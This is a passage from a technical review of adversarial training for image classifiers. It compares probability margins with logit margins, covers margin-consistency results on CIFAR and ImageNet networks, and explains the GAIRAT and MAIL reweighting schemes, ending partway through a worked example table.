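The softmax formula gives an exact relation between the two kinds of margin. The ratio of two class probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so if m is the logit margin, the strongest rival's probability is p_y times e⁻ᵐ. Subtracting it from p_y gives

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y\,(1 - e^{-m})$$

PM therefore has the same sign as the logit margin, but its size also depends on p_y, which depends on the logits of all classes. The table lists some examples, with the true class's logit first.

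| Logits | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

The first two rows have the same logit margin, but a second strong rival class takes some of the probability and lowers PM. With ten classes the effect can be much larger. A logit margin of 2 corresponds to a PM of 0.76 if only one rival matters and 0.39 if all nine are tied. Lowering PM makes some sense because each additional rival adds a boundary that may be closer, but softmax lowers PM by the same amount whether those boundaries are near or far.

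The last two rows are the first row multiplied by 2 and by 0.1. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive factor leaves its decision boundary unchanged, but can put PM anywhere between nearly zero and nearly one. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) rescales a model's logits this way after training, dividing them by a number called the temperature. A temperature far below one makes the model overconfident, and a temperature far above one makes it underconfident. Either can disrupt an attacker's search.

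The logit margin also changes with scale, as Croce and Hein point out for its negative, the CW loss. However, rescaling multiplies every image's logit margin by the same factor, so their order stays the same. With more than two classes, rescaling can reorder images by PM. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 2 over one rival class, with the other eight far behind, and another has a margin of 3 over nine tied rivals. Their PMs are 0.76 and 0.66, so the first image looks safer. After the logits are doubled, the PMs are 0.96 and 0.98, so the second looks safer.

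The scale of the logits can also change within a single training run. Scaling them up lowers the cross-entropy on every image that the network classifies correctly, so minimizing the loss on those images favors larger logits. A PM of 0.9 may therefore not indicate the same distance to the decision boundary late in training as it did early on.

With only two classes, the relation simplifies to

$$\mathrm{PM} = \tanh(m/2)$$

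This function always increases, so PM and the logit margin put images in the same order, but they space them very differently. Raising the logit margin from 1 to 2 raises PM from 0.46 to 0.76, but raising it from 6 to 12 adds only about 0.005 to PM. Once the logit margin passes about 18, PM rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, so images with different logit margins get the same PM.

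This squeezing also weakens any guarantee based on PM. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, apply the Lipschitz bound to probabilities, dividing the gap between the two highest by 2L. In a linear two-class model whose logit margin has slope 1, an image with a logit margin of 10 is exactly 10 from the boundary. Each probability changes fastest at the boundary, at a rate of 1/4, so L is 1/4. The gap for this image is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound from probabilities is about 2, while the bound from logits is 10, the true distance.

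The logit margin has a geometric meaning of its own. Ngnawé and colleagues divide a network into a feature extractor h, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which computes the logit of each class k with a weight vector w_k. In the space of features, the boundary between the predicted class i and a rival j is flat, and the distance to it is

$$d_{ij} = \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q}$$

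where q marks the dual norm. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the denominator is the same for every rival, and the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary in feature space. PM is not proportional to this distance, because softmax bends the scale. But the distance in question is between features, and the feature extractor can stretch or compress distances between images, so whether either margin tracks input-space distance is a matter for measurement.

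Croce and Hein avoid the scale problem by dividing the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 0 this gives 2/4 = 0.5, and doubling the logits gives 4/8 = 0.5. They designed the ratio as an objective for attacks, and it would be an odd measure of closeness to the decision boundary. For logits of 4, 2 and 2 it is 2/2 = 1, the highest possible value, although two classes are now as close to the top class as one was before.

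### The case for normalising

Wang and colleagues chose probabilities over logits because logits have no common range, so average distances may differ greatly between classes. In their illustration, the average is 10 for one class and 100 for another, which makes it hard to compare images from the two classes. Softmax puts every class on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Averages that far apart would be a problem for the logit margin, since almost every image in the second class would look safer than almost every image in the first. But softmax applies the same formula to all images without adjusting for each class's average, and in the two-class case that formula can't change their order. If the illustrative distances were logit margins, the PM of a typical image would be 0.9999 in one class and 1 in the other. Softmax makes the classes comparable by compressing nearly all the differences among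 safe images, including those within each class. Dividing each margin by its class average would address the stated problem more directly.

Compression may still be useful for setting weights, because the differences that remain are mostly among images near a tie or on the wrong side of the decision boundary. In a supplementary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES five times with each kind of margin. With logit margins, the networks averaged 80.44% accuracy on clean images, 53.58% under PGD and 49.20% under AutoAttack. With PMs, they averaged 81.84%, 53.68% and 50.60%. The gain is 1.4 points on clean images and under AutoAttack, well above the variation between runs, but only 0.1 points under PGD.

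This gain is hard to attribute to normalisation because the two margins may use different images. The printed formula for the logit margin uses the clean image, but the PM results are identical to those of the main TRADES experiment, which used the attacked image. If the logit margin experiment followed the printed formula, the fairer comparison is with the clean PM, which reached 49.52% under AutoAttack, only 0.3 points more than the logit margin.

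The result may also depend on the slope of the weighting function, which is adjustable and controls how strongly the weights react to the margin. At the slope chosen for TRADES, the largest possible weight is about 7 times the smallest when PM is the input. Logit margins between −5 and 5 would give a ratio of about 22,000 at the same slope, so the safest images would have almost no effect on training. Wang and colleagues report no separate slope for logit margins, so the experiment may have compared a well-adjusted weighting function with a badly adjusted one.

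Researchers still use the logit margin. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes it as a common measure for choosing which training images to attack, and defines it using the true class, as Wang and colleagues do for PM.

### Which rival class matters

Of the wrong classes, both margins use only the one with the highest score on the image. Holtz and colleagues object that an attack often changes the prediction to a different wrong class. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several perturbation bounds, attacked the images with ten steps of PGD, and checked how the class predicted after the attack ranked among the clean image's logits. In a significant number of cases, it had not been the highest-scoring wrong class on the clean image, and this was more common in the more robust networks.

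This fits the first-order estimate of distance, by which a lower-ranked class can have the nearer boundary if its slope is steeper. PM would then overstate the image's safety. The experiment doesn't establish how often this happens, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the network's answer first changes. The class at the end of the attack may not be the one whose boundary was crossed first, and even that boundary may not be the nearest.

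The objection only partly applies to the attacked PM. When the attack succeeds, the class it reached is by definition the most probable one on the attacked image, so the formula uses the right rival class. The problem remains for the clean PM, and for the attacked PM when the attack fails.

Holtz and colleagues' own remedy is to keep the margins over all classes. Their multi-class margin is a list with one entry for each class j:

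$$\Delta^{(j)}(x, y) = p_y(x) - p_j(x)$$

For probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, with the first class the true one, the list is 0, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. The zero corresponds to the true class, any negative entry means the example is misclassified, and PM is the smallest of the remaining entries. The list therefore includes PM and also identifies each rival class. This could help because networks are more robust on some classes than on others. In their results, networks still classified most images of ships and cars correctly under attack, but misclassified birds, cats and other animals more often.

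A list can't rank images by itself, so Holtz and colleagues trained a small second network to turn it into a weight. On CIFAR-10, this gave 87.1% accuracy on clean images and 57.4% under PGD. When they supplied only the single margin, the figures fell to 84.1% and 54.6%. Supplying the loss on the attacked image instead did almost as well as the full list, with 86.9% and 56.9%. That loss, −log p_y(x′), is also a single number, and it contains no information about which rival is strongest. So leaving out the other rivals may not be the main reason the single margin did worse.

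## Testing whether the margin tracks vulnerability

Weighting training images by their margins makes sense only if images with small margins really are easier to attack, and the definition of a margin doesn't guarantee this. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* contains a simple counterexample with two classes. The logits are

$$z_1(x) = A - n\,\langle x - x_0,\,u\rangle, \qquad z_2(x) = 0$$

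where x₀ is an input whose true class is class 1, and u is a direction of length one. At x₀ the logit margin is A. It falls by n for each unit moved along u, so the decision boundary lies at distance A/n. With A = 10 and n = 1000, the true class has a probability of 0.99995, and the boundary is only 0.01 away. Researchers often test CIFAR-10 networks against Euclidean perturbations of up to 0.5, fifty times as large.

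The example proves that a confident input can lie next to the boundary, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks. Logit margins still rank the example's inputs correctly by distance, because the classifier is linear and has the same slope everywhere. The ranking can go wrong only when the slope differs between inputs. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) has a similar theorem, in which the safe radius around an input depends on the ratio of its logit margin to the local Lipschitz constant.

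Older evidence suggests that confidence does not always reflect distance in practice. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, after both ordinary and adversarial training, even though the networks usually gave both groups high confidence. This result compares two groups of images, but reweighting requires ranking individual images.

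### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one nearer the boundary also has the smaller logit margin:

$$d_{\mathrm{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\mathrm{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\mathrm{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\mathrm{out}}(x_2)$$

Here d_in is the input-space distance and d_out is the logit margin, both for the predicted class. They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for any finite set of inputs and any perturbation bound ε, some threshold λ on the logit margin perfectly separates the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones.

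Consistency is enough because we can set λ to the logit margin of the vulnerable input farthest from the boundary. Every other vulnerable input is at least as close to the boundary, so its margin is at most λ. Every robust input is farther away, so its margin is larger than λ.

To prove that consistency is necessary, suppose that the network gives a larger margin to the input closer to the decision boundary. One input is at distance 0.01 with a margin of 5, and the other is at distance 0.04 with a margin of 3. At a bound of 0.02, only the first input is vulnerable. But any threshold high enough to include its margin of 5 also includes the second input's margin of 3, so no threshold separates the vulnerable input from the robust one.

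The theorem nearly restates the definition, since perfect cut-offs at every distance amount to an ordering. It covers only the perfect case, so it gives no error rate for a network whose ranking is roughly right. It is mainly useful for identifying what to measure.

The margin can detect vulnerable images at a single bound without being fully consistent with their distances to the decision boundary. If it reverses the order of two images at distances of 1/255 and 6/255, detection at 8/255 is unaffected, because both are vulnerable at that bound. But a weighting scheme that distinguishes degrees of vulnerability would give these two images the wrong weights.

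### The test

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most came from RobustBench, and they trained a few themselves. For each network, the test ran as follows:

1. Attack all 10,000 test images with FAB, without limiting the size of the perturbation, and record the distance to the nearest adversarial example found.
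2. Check these distances against the network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.
3. Compute the logit margin of every clean image, and measure how well the margins and the distances agree on the order of the images.
4. Label an image vulnerable if its estimated distance is at most 8/255, and measure how well a threshold on the logit margin finds the vulnerable images.

For step 3 they used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is computed over every pair of images, about 50 million pairs for this test set. It is the share of pairs that the two measures order the same way minus the share that they order differently. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no overall agreement. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.75 means that the margin orders 87.5% of the pairs correctly.

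Step 4 produces an AUROC and a false-positive rate. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one. Guessing would give 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of robust images whose margins fall below the threshold needed to catch 95% of the vulnerable images.

The reference distances are upper bounds found by the FAB attack, so τ measures how well the margin agrees with FAB's distances, not the true ones. Random errors in FAB's distances would tend to lower the correlation. Errors that grew with the margin could raise it, for example if FAB often failed to find the nearest boundary for images the model classifies confidently. The close match with AutoAttack makes a large error of this kind unlikely around 8/255, but one remains possible at greater distances.

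### Results

For 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, AUROC between 93% and 98%, and the false-positive rate between 12% and 33%. The table lists the two exceptions and five of the others. The last two rows show the networks with the highest correlation on each dataset, which use defences by Addepalli and colleagues (2021) and by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021).

| Network | Dataset | Kendall's τ | AUROC (%) | False positives (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
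|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.5 | 82.6 | 41.4 |
| DyART | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| MART, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 93.0 | 29.8 | 39.1 |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 94.6 | 30.9 | 42.2 |
| Mądry's method, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 95.4 | 23.2 | 36.9 |
| Addepalli | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 97.9 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Rade | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98.0 | 12.4 | 28.9 |

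In most adversarially trained networks, the logit margin is a good but far from perfect guide to which images are vulnerable. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 images are vulnerable and 4,000 are robust. At the false-positive rate of the network trained with Mądry's method, a threshold that flags 5,700 vulnerable images also flags about 930 robust ones.

The pattern also held in other settings. For ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against Euclidean perturbations, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 at a bound of 0.5. For five ImageNet networks, tested on 1,000 images at a bound of 4/255, they ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. The false-positive rates were 6% to 22% for these CIFAR-10 networks and 25% to 36% for the ImageNet networks.

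A more robust network doesn't necessarily have a higher correlation. The DyART network has one of the highest robust accuracies in the comparison but the second-lowest correlation. The network trained with Mądry's method has a typical correlation, even though its robust accuracy is the lowest of the CIFAR-10 group.

Margins can be used to estimate robust accuracy without attacking the whole test set. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images and chose the margin threshold that best reproduced the robust accuracy on them. They then estimated robust accuracy on the full test set as the share of its 10,000 images that were correctly classified and had margins above the threshold. The estimates were close to the accuracy listed on RobustBench for the consistent networks, but not for the two exceptions.

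### Two networks that fail the test

The two exceptions are an MMA network from Ding and colleagues (2020) and a DyART network from Xu and colleagues (2023). (The paper's main table cites Wu and colleagues for the MMA network, but the text and a later table cite Ding and colleagues.) Both methods train a network to increase the input-space distance itself, so one might have expected them to do especially well.

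The logit margin of the MMA network has a τ of 0.28, which means that it orders 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. For the DyART network, the figure is about 72%. The DyART network's false-positive rate is as bad as the MMA network's, despite a seemingly tolerable AUROC of 83%, so a fair number of its vulnerable images have logit margins as large as those of most robust images. A scheme that weighted images by this margin would treat these vulnerable images as safe.

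The final layer explains little of this mismatch. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the test with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space instead of the logit margin. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.32 for the MMA network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the DyART network, and it changed by at most 0.03 for the other networks they checked this way. The mismatch must therefore arise mostly in the feature extractor, which maps pixels to features.

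Two networks are too few to conclude that the training methods are at fault. An MMA network with the same architecture in the Euclidean group had the lowest correlation of the ten, 0.66, but its detection results were good, with an AUROC of 96% and a false-positive rate of 22%.

### Why consistency might hold

Adversarial training indirectly encourages a small Lipschitz constant L. However, a small L doesn't guarantee margin consistency, because it only limits each margin to at most L times the input-space distance to the decision boundary. If L is 100, an image at distance 0.01 can have a margin of at most 1, and an image at distance 0.05 can have a margin of at most 5. The nearer image could therefore have a margin of 0.8 and the farther one a margin of 0.3, which would rank them in the wrong order.

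A lower limit is also needed. If every margin is at least ℓ times the distance to the boundary, the margins rank two images correctly whenever one is more than L/ℓ times as far from the boundary as the other. With ℓ = 50 and L = 100, the margins could still rank images at distances of 0.03 and 0.05 in the wrong order, but not images at 0.01 and 0.05.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a stronger condition as an explanation, that the feature extractor acts locally like an isometry (a map that preserves distances), up to a constant scaling factor. If the distance an image moves in feature space to reach the boundary is always proportional to the distance it moves in pixels, then the logit margin is also proportional to the distance in pixels. They require this only in directions perpendicular to the boundary. It couldn't hold in every direction, because a feature extractor typically reduces 3,072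 pixel values to a few hundred features.

The distance between the features of each image and those of its nearest adversarial example correlated with both the input-space distance and the logit margin. The hypothesis predicts these correlations, but they don't establish it. The scaling factor also has to be the same for every image. If a feature extractor stretched distances tenfold around one image and a hundredfold around another, it would be a local isometry in both places, but the margins could still rank the two images wrongly. The correlations suggest that the factor doesn't vary too much in most robust networks. They don't explain why adversarial training would keep it steady, or why it apparently varies more in the two exceptions.

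### Learning a better score

For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network that uses the features to predict the distance. It has five layers of 512 units and returns a single number, which they call a pseudo-margin. They used 5,000 training images, held back 1,000 of them for validation, and minimised the squared difference between this number and the estimated distance.

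| Network | Score | Kendall's τ | AUROC (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5 | 82.6 |
| MMA | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5 | 51.1 |
| DyART | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| DyART | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7 | 33.0 |

The features therefore contain information about distance that the logit margin does not capture. But both correlations remain below those of all 30 consistent networks, and the pseudo-margin for MMA still flags half of the robust images.

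A pseudo-margin would be awkward to use during training. As the main network changed, FAB would have to remeasure the 5,000 distances, which takes about 100 minutes at Croce and Hein's speed, and the small network would need retraining on the new features. For a finished network, both steps are needed only once, and scoring a new image then takes only a forward pass.

### From these results to training weights

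The results for the 30 networks are the best evidence that an easily computed margin can be used in place of distance. But they come from logit margins for the predicted class on test images in fully trained networks, whereas Wang and colleagues use probability margins for the true class on training images while the network is still being trained.

Using the true class makes a difference only for misclassified images. For these, Ngnawé and colleagues measure how far each image is from losing its wrong label, which isn't the measurement a training method needs.

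The switch from logits to probabilities matters more. Ngnawé and colleagues list the logit margin below which 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 fall. Among the CIFAR-10 networks for which they give it, this threshold ranges from 1.20 to 11.04, so the same logit margin can indicate a robust image in one network and a vulnerable one in another. In the network with the highest threshold, a ResNet-18 trained with Mądry's method, an image at the threshold has a clean PM of at least 0.9998, whatever the logits of the other classes are. Some vulnerable images thus have PMs very close to 1, and any smooth function of PM would give them nearly the same weight as the safest images, even though the logit margin ranks the images fairly well.

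For the TRADES network with the same architecture, the threshold is 4.11, which corresponds to a PM between 0.86 and 0.97. How much information PM loses therefore depends heavily on the training objective. The attacked PM is less affected because the attack first lowers the true class's probability, but Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test margins on attacked training images.

Their results also bear on Wang and colleagues' reason for normalising, that average distances could differ between classes. In one strongly consistent network, the classes whose images lay farther from the boundary also had larger logit margins, and the correlation between distance and margin stayed strong within each class. The differences between classes therefore reflected real differences in vulnerability, and removing them would make the ranking worse. In a weakly consistent network, the correlation varied a lot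 from class to class.

Ngnawé and colleagues warn that consistency may disappear through neural collapse, which can occur when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class then gather around a single point. If they all reached that point, every image of a class would have the same logit margin, even if their distances to the boundary differed. In practice collapse is incomplete, and the remaining differences may be enough to rank the images. But neural collapse describes the features of training images, so good results on test images are only indirect evidence about the margins a training method would use.

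None of the networks in the comparison was trained with margin weights. The closest is the one trained with MART, which uses a class probability to weight one term of its loss. Its correlation of 0.68 is the lowest of the 30 consistent networks. The four other ResNet-18 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues trained in the same setup had correlations from 0.72 to 0.77. One network per method isn't enough to conclude that weighting weakens the link between margin and distance, but MART's low correlation and the two exceptions are together a reason to measure the link again after changing the training objective.

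### Margins and step counts

To compare PM with step count, Wang and colleagues grouped training images by step count and drew a box plot of the clean PM in each group. The medians differed little between high counts, such as 7 and 9. The PMs varied widely within each group, with many outliers. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the step count is unstable.

The plot shows that the two measures disagree, but not which is more reliable, because neither is a distance. When an image has a high clean PM and a low step count, the PM is misleading. PGD crossed the boundary within the bound, so the image is certainly vulnerable, perhaps because of a steep slope, as in the counterexample. When an image has a low PM and the highest step count, either measure could be wrong. The image may be safe because its slope is shallow, or PGD may have missed an adversarial example.

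The similar medians at high counts are easier to explain, because PGD with Wang and colleagues' steps of 2/255 can reach the bound of 8/255 in four steps. Counts of 7 and 9 therefore don't indicate different distances, and a measure of true distance might well have shown the same flat pattern. Distances from FAB for the same images would have helped to show whether it did, but Wang and colleagues judged PM mainly by the accuracy of networks trained with it.

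### Later tests

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured what a clean margin leaves out. They took 42 pretrained image encoders, kept them fixed, and trained a linear classifier on top of each for 100 ImageNet classes. For every correctly classified image they divided the logit margin by the largest drop that its gradient predicts within the bound:

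$$\lambda = \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\epsilon\,\|\nabla z_y(x) - \nabla z_k(x)\|_q}$$

where k is the strongest rival on the clean image. This is the first-order distance estimate for that rival, expressed as a multiple of ε. If the network were linear, an image would survive every attack against that rival exactly when λ was above 1.

For a real network, Huang and colleagues add two corrections. The shortfall κ is the part of the predicted drop that a single step fails to achieve, and the drift ρ is the extra drop that PGD achieves beyond the single step, both as fractions of the predicted drop. The image survives the attack if

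$$\lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho > 0$$

For an image with λ = 2, κ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.8 and the attack fails. If a longer attack raises ρ to 1.4, the total falls to −0.1 and the attack succeeds, though the clean margin and the slope have not changed.

Shortfall and drift often cancelled out. In one vision transformer, Huang and colleagues selected images with λ between 1 and 4 for which the drop achieved by ten-step PGD was within 10% of the prediction. Of the images with little shortfall and little drift, 91.7% survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of those where a large shortfall and a large drift had cancelled out. So images with similar margins, even after dividing by the slope, can have very different chances of surviving a strong attack.

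The same experiments show that margins on attacked images can be misleading when the attack is too short. With the encoder ViT-B/16, 60.1% of correctly classified images were still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD, but only 8.4% were after 200 steps. About half of the images therefore had a positive margin after the short attack even though they were vulnerable. For another encoder, the drop was only 2 percentage points. These encoders are much more fragile than the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested. Huang and colleagues had to use very small bounds, 0.375/255 in the maximum norm, to keep enough images correctly classified under the short attack. The size of the problem may be quite different in adversarially trained networks.

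Margins do better against changes that nobody has optimised. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to images, such as a small rotation, blur or noise. They proved that if a change alters the predicted class, the clean logit margin m can't have been larger than a multiple of the movement in the logits:

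$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|z(x') - z(x)\|_2$$

The class can change only if the top logit's fall and a rival logit's rise add up to at least m. The factor √2 arises because the changes in two logits add up to at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the logits' movement. If the logits move by a length of 2, these changes total at most 2√2, or about 2.83, so an image with a margin of 3 keeps its class.

Kalita and Singh turned this into a threshold on the clean margin. They measured the largest logit movement for each image in a calibration set and chose a threshold that exceeded √2 times this movement for, say, 95% of the images. A new image from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of being above the threshold and still switching class under one of the six changes. The bound held in all 84 of their runs. It assumes that the changes to a new image are comparable with those in the calibration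 set, and an attacker breaks this assumption by choosing a change that moves the logits as far as possible.

They also tested confidence on images attacked with PGD. At a bound of 2/255, the highest class probability separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence. Detecting attacked images is a different task from finding vulnerable clean ones. PM also largely avoids the problem in training, where the true label is available, because an attacked image with high confidence in the wrong class has a strongly negative PM.

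Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) also use the term "margin consistency" in medical imaging, but they test it differently. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, they trained networks to classify 143 microscope slides of lung tumours and gave more weight to slides with small logit margins. They report Kendall correlations between the logit margin and the feature-space margin of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, and present these as support for margin consistency. With a linear final layer, however, the feature-space margin is the smallest logit difference after each is divided by the distance between the corresponding weight vectors, so the two margins are bound to be related. The study reports no input-space distances from an attack, so its correlations are not comparable with those of Ngnawé and colleagues.

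## Turning margins into training weights

Reweighting multiplies each training image's loss by a number that is larger the closer the image is estimated to be to the decision boundary. Cross-entropy already gives hard images more influence on each update, because it is large for images that the network gets wrong and close to zero for those it classifies correctly with high confidence. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* gives two reasons for adding weights anyway: adversarial training leaves networks short of capacity, and the loss on attacked images is a poor measure of which images matter.

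### Limited capacity and the blocking effect

A ResNet-18 can fit all of CIFAR-10's unaltered training images, but it can't fit them all when they are attacked, at least not in 100 epochs (passes through the training set). Much larger networks reduced the error on attacked training images only modestly, and a slightly larger perturbation bound raised it a lot. At a bound of 16/255, even the error on unaltered training images hardly reached zero.

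The paper argues that keeping the network's answer constant over a whole neighbourhood of each image takes a lot of capacity because the neighbourhood's volume is exponentially large. The volume is in fact minute, since each side of the neighbourhood is only 2ε long and there are 3,072 dimensions. But the neighbourhood has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and the network has to give the right answer at all of them, so the paper's conclusion is still plausible.

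The network's capacity then has to go to the images where it is most useful. As training proceeds, PGD fails to fool the network on more and more of the training images. The paper argues that learning from this growing majority mostly reinforces what the network has already learned, and leaves less capacity for the images on which PGD still succeeds. It argues that this causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images.

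Some evidence suggests that weighting examples delays robust overfitting. In five runs with a large network, ordinary adversarial training reached its best accuracy under PGD at epoch 60 or 61, just after the first cut in the learning rate. GAIRAT, the paper's weighted method, reached its best at epoch 90 or 92.

But a shortage of capacity is an odd explanation for overfitting, which usually affects models with more capacity than they need. In the paper's experiments, a small convolutional network overfitted less than a ResNet-18. GAIRAT also had a higher error than ordinary adversarial training on attacked training images but a lower error on attacked test images. It may therefore help by making the network fit most of the training set less closely, an explanation that doesn't assume a shortage of capacity.

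The other reason for weighting is what the paper calls the blocking effect. In ordinary training, the size of the loss separates important images from unimportant ones. This is clearest in a support vector machine, where points far on the correct side of the boundary have zero loss and don't affect the boundary. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that maximise the loss, so it learns to prevent large losses. The size of the loss then distinguishes less well between images, and explicit weights are needed to restore the difference.

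The paper argues for the blocking effect but doesn't measure it. One way to do so would be to compare the spread of losses in ordinary and adversarial training. If the effect is real, it supports some weights better than others. A step count and a margin on the clean image both contain information that the final loss lacks. The attacked PM, which Wang and colleagues prefer, is computed from the same output as the loss. With two classes it equals 2p_y(x′) − 1, so any weight computed from it is a function of that image's loss. Multiplying the loss by such a weight makes the loss steeper but adds no information about the image. With more classes, the attacked PM adds only the probability of the strongest rival class.

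### GAIRAT's weight

GAIRAT computes its weight from the step count κ, with a maximum of T steps:

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(c + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/T)\right)}{2}$$

The number c shifts the curve (the paper writes it as λ). With T = 10 and c = 0, the weights are:

| Step count κ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

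GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum over the batch. Images with counts up to 3 get nearly the same weight, but the weight then falls steeply as the count rises. An image that stays correctly classified through all ten steps gets about 1/22,000 the weight of one that the network misclassifies from the start. Setting c to −1 moves the midpoint from a count of 5 to 4, and a very large c makes all weights equal, which gives ordinary adversarial training.

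The paper describes the best choice of function as an open question and tries two alternatives to the tanh rule. One decreases linearly from 1 to 1/11. The other applies a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), to the same expression as the tanh, and its largest weight is about 150 times its smallest. Because (1 + tanh u)/2 equals σ(2u), the tanh rule is also a sigmoid, but twice as steep. The tanh rule gave the highest accuracy under PGD, and lowering c raised that accuracy further but reduced accuracy on clean images. Both results favour stronger weighting, but only against PGD, the attack against which GAIRAT does best.

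The paper doesn't fix a weight for images that the network misclassifies without an attack. It suggests giving large weights to those near the decision boundary and perhaps discarding those far from it as outliers. In the experiments, however, all of these images get large weights.

### MAIL step by step

Wang and colleagues call their method MAIL, for margin-aware instance reweighting learning. It replaces the step count with a probability margin. One update works as follows:

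1. Draw a batch of m training images. The experiments use 128.
2. Attack each image with PGD from a random start, with 10 steps of 2/255 and a bound of 8/255.
3. Compute each image's margin PMᵢ. The main experiments use the attacked PM, out of the three versions that the method allows.
4. Turn each margin into a raw weight, wᵢ = σ(−γ(PMᵢ − β)).
5. Rescale the raw weights so that they average one over the batch, ωᵢ = m wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_m).
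6. Multiply each image's loss by ωᵢ, add any unweighted terms, and update the network's parameters with one gradient step.

The bias β is the margin at which the raw weight is one half. The slope γ controls how quickly the weight changes around that point. A slope of zero gives every image the same weight.

Rescaling the weights to average one within each batch keeps the loss roughly the same size as in unweighted training. It also makes an image's weight depend on the rest of its batch, so the same margin can get a large weight among safe images and almost none among vulnerable ones. Wang and colleagues also state that the weights sum to one, which would shrink the loss by a factor of m, the batch size, but their algorithm makes their average one.

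MAIL comes in three forms, which apply the weights to different parts of the loss. Here λ is the multiplier from TRADES and MART. Wang and colleagues call it β, the letter that they also use for the bias. MAIL-AT weights the whole loss of ordinary adversarial training:

$$-\sum_i \omega_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i')$$

MAIL-TRADES weights only the term that penalises a change in the output:

$$-\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x_i')\,\|\,p(x_i)\right)$$

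MAIL-MART weights MART's two terms for the attacked image and leaves the remaining one alone:

$$\sum_i \Big[\omega_i\Big(-\log p_{y_i}(x_i') - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y_i} p_k(x_i')\big)\Big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x_i')\,\|\,p(x_i)\right)\left(1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)\right)\Big]$$

The settings differ a good deal:

| Form | Slope γ | Bias β | Multiplier λ | Loss that PGD maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
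| MAIL-AT | 10 | −0.5 | none | Cross-entropy |
| MAIL-TRADES | 2 | 0 | 5 | KL divergence |
| MAIL-MART | 2 | 0 | 6 | Cross-entropy |

The training commands that Wang and colleagues published with their code use the same slopes and biases as the paper for MAIL-AT and MAIL-TRADES. The paper doesn't explain why the two methods need such different values.

### A worked batch

Suppose a batch has four images with attacked PMs of 0.6, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.8, so the attack has defeated the last two.

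With MAIL-AT's settings, the image at −0.4 has the raw weight σ(−10 × (−0.4 + 0.5)) = σ(−1), or about 0.269. The four raw weights add up to 1.224, so rescaling multiplies each by 4/1.224, or about 3.27, and this image ends up with a weight of 0.88. The same calculation for the other images, and for MAIL-TRADES, gives:

| Attacked PM | Raw weight, MAIL-AT | Final weight, MAIL-AT | Raw weight, MAIL-TRADES | Final weight, MAIL-TRADES |
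|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00002 | 0.00 | 0.231 | 0.42 |
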